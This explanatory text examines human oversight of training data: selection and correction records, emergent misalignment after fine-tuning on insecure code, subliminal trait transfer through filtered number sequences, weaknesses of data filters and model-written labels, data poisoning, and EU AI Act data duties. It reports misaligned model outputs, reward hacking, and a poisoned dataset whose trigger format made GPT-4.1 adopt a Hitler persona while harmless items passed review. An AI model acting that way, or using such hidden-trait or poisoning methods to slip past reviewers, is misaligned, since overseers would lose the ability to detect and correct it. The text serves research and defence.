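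Sporring suggests estimating how many mistakes a reviewer catches by having a second person independently check a random sample of the items the reviewer saw but didn't correct. If the second person checks 190 of the 950 uncorrected items and finds ten mistakes, there are probably about 50 in all 950, so the reviewer caught roughly half of the mistakes. An "approve" button would help separate items that people judged from items they skipped, but people can press it without looking carefully, so the tool would still need the random check. Approval also takes time. In a large study of image annotation by Benenson and colleagues (2019), people took about four seconds to decide that an outline needed no correction.

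## What this means for human oversight of training data

A person who corrects labels works on whatever training set they receive, while a person who chooses the examples decides what goes into it. Selective labelling therefore looks like a natural way to oversee a model. The case for it has four premises:

1. The examples largely determine what the model learns.
2. The person who chose the examples knows why each one is there.
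3. Other people can inspect the record of those choices.
4. The model learns what the examples mean to the person who chose them.

If all four were true, an overseer could roughly predict the model's behavior by reading its training set. They are nearly true for a small hate speech filter taught by one moderator. For large language models, the first three need qualifying, and experiments since 2025 contradict the fourth.

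### Whether the examples determine what the model learns

What a learner picks up from a set of examples depends on the learner as well as the examples. In an earlier example, the same labelled point taught one learner a slope of 2 and another a slope of 1. The learner matters much more with language models, because developers usually *fine-tune* them, which means training a pretrained model further on a small dataset.

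Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organisation, showed in 2025 how much this can matter. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant's answer contains a security flaw. Nothing in the examples mentions the flaw. They fine-tuned several models on this data and then asked them questions unrelated to programming.

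After extra training, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave clearly *misaligned* answers, meaning harmful or hostile to people, to 20% of a selected set of questions and 5.9% of a larger set. For example, it praised the Nazis and advised a user who was fed up with her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze. Without that training, it almost never gave such answers. Betley and colleagues named the effect *emergent misalignment*.

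The same data affected other models differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked it for code. An overseer who had only the 6,000 examples could not have predicted these differences.

An overseer who also has the starting model can better predict how fine-tuning will affect its answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helps predict how aligned its answer will be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 822 questions were from the fine-tuning data in the starting model's internal representation. Questions closer to the data got more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations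 of model and dataset, using the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest, though the pattern appeared at many layers.

### Whether the person knows why each example is there

Betley and colleagues knew exactly why they had included each example. They wanted a model that wrote insecure code, to test whether it could describe its own behaviour. The model also gave misaligned answers, which surprised them, and Betley called the result "a totally accidental finding". The reason for including an example shows what someone intended, but the example's effect on the model can be quite different.

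People also forget their reasons or change them. In the study of concept evolution described earlier, even experts labelled many pages differently after four weeks. If an overseer asks a moderator in June why a comment went into the training set in March, the moderator may answer using their June concept rather than the one they had in March. A tool that prompts people for a short reason when they choose each example avoids this, though it slows them down.

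Even accurate reasons cover only what the person included, not the kinds of case they never thought of.

### What an overseer can learn from different records

Selective labelling, active learning and output correction each leave a different record.

| Record | What it can contain | What an overseer can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection record | The chosen items and labels, the searches that found them, and any written reasons | What the person thought the concept covered, and which exceptions they considered | Which cases never came to mind |
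| Query log | The items the learner asked about, their scores, the model version and the answers | Where the model was uncertain, and whether the stated strategy really picked those items | Which mistakes the model made confidently, and what the person would have considered important |
| Correction log | The outputs on display and the changes a person made | Which mistakes somebody noticed, and how they fixed them | Whether the unchanged outputs were right |

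Suppose a hate speech filter keeps blocking members of a minority who use a slur about themselves, and an overseer wants to know why. The selection record might show that the moderator labelled several such comments as hateful and wrote "contains a slur" as the reason. The overseer would know that the moderator had applied a rule too broadly. A query log would show whether the learner ever queried such comments and how the moderator labelled them, but a comment's score would explain only why the learner queried it. A correction log would show whether the filter's mistake ever appeared on somebody's screen.

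An overseer can check a query log by calculation, which isn't possible with a moderator's reasoning about what to label. Anyone with the saved model and the pool can recompute the scores and confirm that the learner queried the right items.

According to Sporring, a useful correction log has to store the output the person saw and the version of the model that produced it, because a mark makes sense only as a response to that output. The log should also record when the person looked and changed nothing, even though silence doesn't prove approval. If people can move around the material themselves, the log should include their navigation, since that is also a form of selection.

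All three records describe material that a person or an algorithm chose for a purpose, so they can't replace a random test sample. They are most informative under version control, because an overseer can then see which change to the data came just before a change in the model.

### Whether the model learns what the examples mean to the person

An overseer who read the 6,000 coding examples would have seen bad code and could reasonably have expected a model that writes bad code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe two control experiments from the original study that help explain why the model learned something broader. In one, the answers to the same requests contained secure code, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. In the other, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such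 as teaching a security course. These models did not become broadly misaligned either, at least on ordinary questions.

The code was identical, so the difference must come from the requests. Betley and colleagues suggested that when a user asks for flawed code, the request explains the assistant's answer, which need not mean that the assistant intends harm. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested a related idea by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. Models trained with the instruction gave far fewer misaligned answers once it was removed. According to the paper, the instruction accounts for the bad behaviour, so training changes the model's general character less.

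These remedies can hide the problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on the teaching version of the data and asked them questions worded like the training requests. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but GPT-4o only 0.3%. Models trained with the "evil assistant" instruction became misaligned again under some harmless instructions, including one to be "maximally truth-seeking".

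Diluting the bad data had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A team that relied on standard tests would have approved the model, although a person who read the recipes would have spotted the poison.

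The form of training data can also affect what a model learns. Li and colleagues rewrote training data in a different form while keeping the content the same. In one example, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and it names out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the function returns the same sentence. Models trained on the code versions were misaligned 52.5% less often on average, even though a human reader would say that the two datasets teach the same thing.

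The effect also spreads to topics and tasks an overseer might not test. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one of 12 combinations of topic (medicine, finance or sport) and task (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing or summarising). Misalignment spread more to other topics within the same task than to other tasks on the same topic. So a model trained to tutor badly in medicine is more likely to tutor badly in finance than to write bad summaries of medical texts. Training on good answers from almost any one combination reversed most of the damage. Dubiński and colleagues also found that good data helped, but after 10,000 good examples, 0.41% of their GPT-4o model's answers were still misaligned when the prompt resembled the original coding data.

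*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models and 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, such as deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways. The paper describes the cause as contested. Some researchers think fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned "persona" already in the model, others point to the intent the data implies, and others to the training process itself. Until researchers settle this, an overseer can't reliably predict from a dataset what a model will learn.

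### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a careful reader can't always see that something is wrong with training examples, as they can in emergent misalignment. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers, which they filtered to remove any reference to the trait. A student model initially identical to the teacher then trained on the numbers, and afterwards named the owl as its favourite animal more often. They called this *subliminal learning*. Askin and colleagues note that misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, through numbers, code and written reasoning.

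Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 number sequences per teacher and discarded every reply that contained anything else. Before training, the model named a cat in 8% of its answers when asked which animal it loved. This rose to 42% after training on numbers from a teacher that loved cats and to 39% when the teacher hated cats, so these students had picked up the topic but mostly not the attitude. The attitude did matter for other traits. Students named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that students can pick up traits related to the teacher's.

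Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If student and teacher start from the same weights (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts), a small training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever that output is about. They found no transfer between models with unrelated starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested many more pairs of small models and found that transfer can occur without shared starting weights, but is usually much weaker. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did, and the typical increase in those cases.

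| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only the teacher's frequencies. This preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer in one family of models, and between 5% and 36% in another. An overseer could count the numbers, but wouldn't know that a slight excess of some of them reflected a preference for bears.

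Inspecting the trained model can reveal what inspecting the data misses. Amjith and colleagues translated the change in a student's weights into the words it made more likely, and this identified the trait of nearly every student. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for a trait without any list of candidates. They have one teacher generate data for several different tasks and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on each dataset. Each copy's weights change by some amount Δ. The skills the copies learn differ from task to task, but a trait that the teacher passes on regardless of the task should appear in every Δ to about the same degree. The method therefore calculates

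$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\|S^{-1}\bar\Delta\|}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and *S* measures how much the changes vary between tasks. Multiplying by the inverse of *S* shrinks the directions in which the tasks disagree.

Suppose three copies change by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 1, 4 and 7 in the direction of some skill. The averages are 1 and 4, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.02 and 6. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.67 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely towards the trait. The researchers then exaggerate that direction in the model and read what it writes. In their tests, a model with an exaggerated trait mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions.

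The method always returns some direction, even if the teacher passed on no trait, so a person has to interpret it. It can also miss a trait that passes through some tasks but not others. The experiments covered only preferences for animals, and a tendency to deceive may be harder to recognise than a habit of mentioning owls.

### Filters as taught concepts

One person spending 30 seconds on each example could read 6,000 in 50 hours, but a corpus of a billion documents would take more than 4,000 years of full-time work. Nobody can choose each item in a corpus that large, so people teach a filter a concept, such as "explains how to carry out a cyberattack", and use it to select which documents to keep. If the filter learns from 1,000 labelled documents, each label influences whether a million others are kept, on average.

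Teaching such a filter raises the same problems as teaching one for hate speech. Suppose one document in 10,000 is about cyberattacks, and the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly removes 1% of everything else.

| | In the corpus | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| About cyberattacks | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Other documents | 999,900,000 | 9,999,000 | 989,901,000 |

More than 99% of the removed documents are harmless. They would probably include many guides to defending a network, which look a lot like guides to attacking one. The 5,000 harmful documents that remain may all be of a kind the filter's teacher didn't think of. They make up about 0.0005% of what is left. The smallest share of bad data that Dubiński and colleagues describe as still causing misalignment was 5%, so their result doesn't show that these documents would do harm.

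Suppose the developer then trains a model on the filtered corpus, and it scores only slightly lower on a hacking test than before. The filter may have missed relevant documents, or a model good at programming may be able to work out attacks without them. In the second case, a better filter for the same concept would not help much.

A filter can also apply its concept perfectly and still miss the cause of the harm. In subliminal learning, the filter removes everything that mentions the trait, but a model trained on the remaining data still acquires it. Askin and colleagues cite a similar result from production systems on *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded instead of doing the task. Removing the episodes of reward hacking from the training data did not remove the misalignment that followed. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent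 Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

An overseer of a filtered corpus can inspect the filter's definition, its training examples, and random samples of what it removed and what it kept. These show whether the filter follows the concept its teacher had in mind. Checking whether that was the right concept requires training a model on the filtered data and testing how it behaves.

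### Who the teacher is when a language model writes the labels

Language models now supply many of the labels used to train filters. If a moderator writes a policy and a language model applies it to a million comments, the moderator is the teacher only where the policy makes the right label clear. In other cases, the label depends on how the model interprets the policy. For example, a policy against "attacks on a religious group" doesn't specify whether a joke about a vicar counts, so the model labels such jokes by its own interpretation, perhaps thousands of times, without anybody noticing that there was a decision to make.

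People can check every label in a small dataset. Domingues and colleagues sorted 3,202 test questions into 15 subjects by using GPT-5 for the first labels, taking a majority vote where the model's label was uncertain, and then reviewing every label themselves. This kind of review works best if the reviewer decides on a label before seeing the model's, because of the anchoring effect described earlier.

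With a large dataset, people can check only a sample. If a reviewer examines 300 random labels and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%. In a set of ten million labels, up to 100,000 could still be wrong, and they may all concern the same kind of comment. A random sample is good for estimating the overall error rate, but reviewers should also look at cases the policy doesn't settle, where a person's decision adds the most.

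People and models may also disagree because the concept is vague. Li and colleagues rated how "evil" 200 answers were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4's ratings of 1,000 answers agreed about as well with those of models from two other companies. Li and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that the ratings were reliable, but 0.60 is only moderate. Without a figure for how well two people agree, it's impossible to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the model's mistakes and how much from the vagueness of "evil". Agreement between models is even weaker evidence of reliability, since models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes.

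Checking labels can't detect a trait that the labelling model passes on in some other way. Askin and colleagues tested training in which the student writes all the text itself and the misaligned teacher only scores each *token*, a word or piece of a word. The student still became misaligned, more than when it trained on text the teacher had written. When they changed the data but kept the same teacher, the amount of misalignment the student acquired changed, but the teacher determined which topics and tasks the misalignment affected most. They conclude that safe training of this kind depends on the teacher's alignment as well as the content of the data.

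A score for every token carries much more information than one label per comment, so this experiment doesn't show that "hateful" and "acceptable" labels can pass on a trait. It does give teams a reason to record which model wrote their labels. The results of Tang and colleagues suggest that using a labelling model unrelated to the one being trained is safer, though not guaranteed to be safe.

### Why the right to select is a security question

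Optimal teaching searches for the data that will bring a learner to a chosen target. An attacker who wants to corrupt a model has the same problem with a different target. Zhu and colleagues write this attack, called *data poisoning*, in the same two-level form as teaching:

$$\min_{\delta,\,\hat\theta}\; \|\hat\theta - \theta^*\| + \eta\,\|\delta\| \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \hat\theta = A(D + \delta)$$

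*D* is the existing training set, δ is the attacker's change to it, *A* is the learning algorithm and θ\* is the model the attacker wants. A teacher's objective penalizes each example, but an attacker's penalizes the size of δ because a large change is easier to notice.

An attacker can weaken a filter by adding only correctly labelled examples to its training data, so a reviewer who looks for wrong labels would miss the attack. Suppose a filter averages the hostility scores of the hateful comments in its training set, does the same for the acceptable ones, and sets its threshold halfway between the two averages. Four hateful comments average 0.8 and four acceptable ones average 0.2, so the threshold is 0.5. The attacker adds four correctly labelled hateful comments that each score 1.0. The hateful average rises to 0.9 and the threshold to 0.55, so a hateful comment that scores 0.52 now gets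 through.

The same can happen with language models. Dubiński and colleagues describe a dataset from earlier work by Betley and others that mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 behaved normally, but when a user asked for that format, it gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers and became broadly misaligned. The harm came from the combination of answers, and nearly every answer was harmless on its own, so a reviewer who approved items one at a time could have passed all 90.

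Selective labelling is easier to abuse than random sampling because it needs so few examples. Two examples can teach any threshold, so anyone who controls both controls the threshold. An attacker would usually have to change more examples in a random sample of 3,000, and the team could compare that sample with a fresh one. A team can reduce the risk by limiting who may add examples, recording who added each one, and having a second person review additions as a group. The reviewer should also test the model before and after the additions, since harmful additions may look fine.

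### Data duties under the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to manage and examine their training data. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards needed for compliance were late. According to the law firm Cooley, the change took effect on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

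The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires developers to have suitable practices for managing their training, validation and test data. These must cover:

- design choices, and how much suitable data the system needs
- how the developer collected the data and where it came from
- preparation steps such as labelling, cleaning and updating
- assumptions about what the data measure and represent
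- possible biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and measures to prevent them
- gaps in the data, and how to address them

The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. They must suit the place and setting where people will use the system. If a system doesn't learn from data, these rules apply only to its test data.

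Checking for bias can require sensitive information, such as applicants' religion when testing whether a hiring model treats religious groups equally. The amended Act moves the permission to process such data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. The wording, available in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows this processing only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The 2026 regulation also extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers of other AI systems.

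A good selection record would help with several of these duties, because it would document where examples came from, how people labelled them and what they assumed. It wouldn't show that the data are representative, so the developer would still need to compare the data with a random sample from the setting where people will use the system.

Most of the duties concern properties that a person can check by examining the data. The number sequences in the subliminal learning experiments might pass that check, since they contain no visible errors or references to the trait. The duty to record the data's origin is more useful here, because an overseer would then know that a model had generated the numbers. If the record also named the model, the overseer could test it for traits it might pass on.
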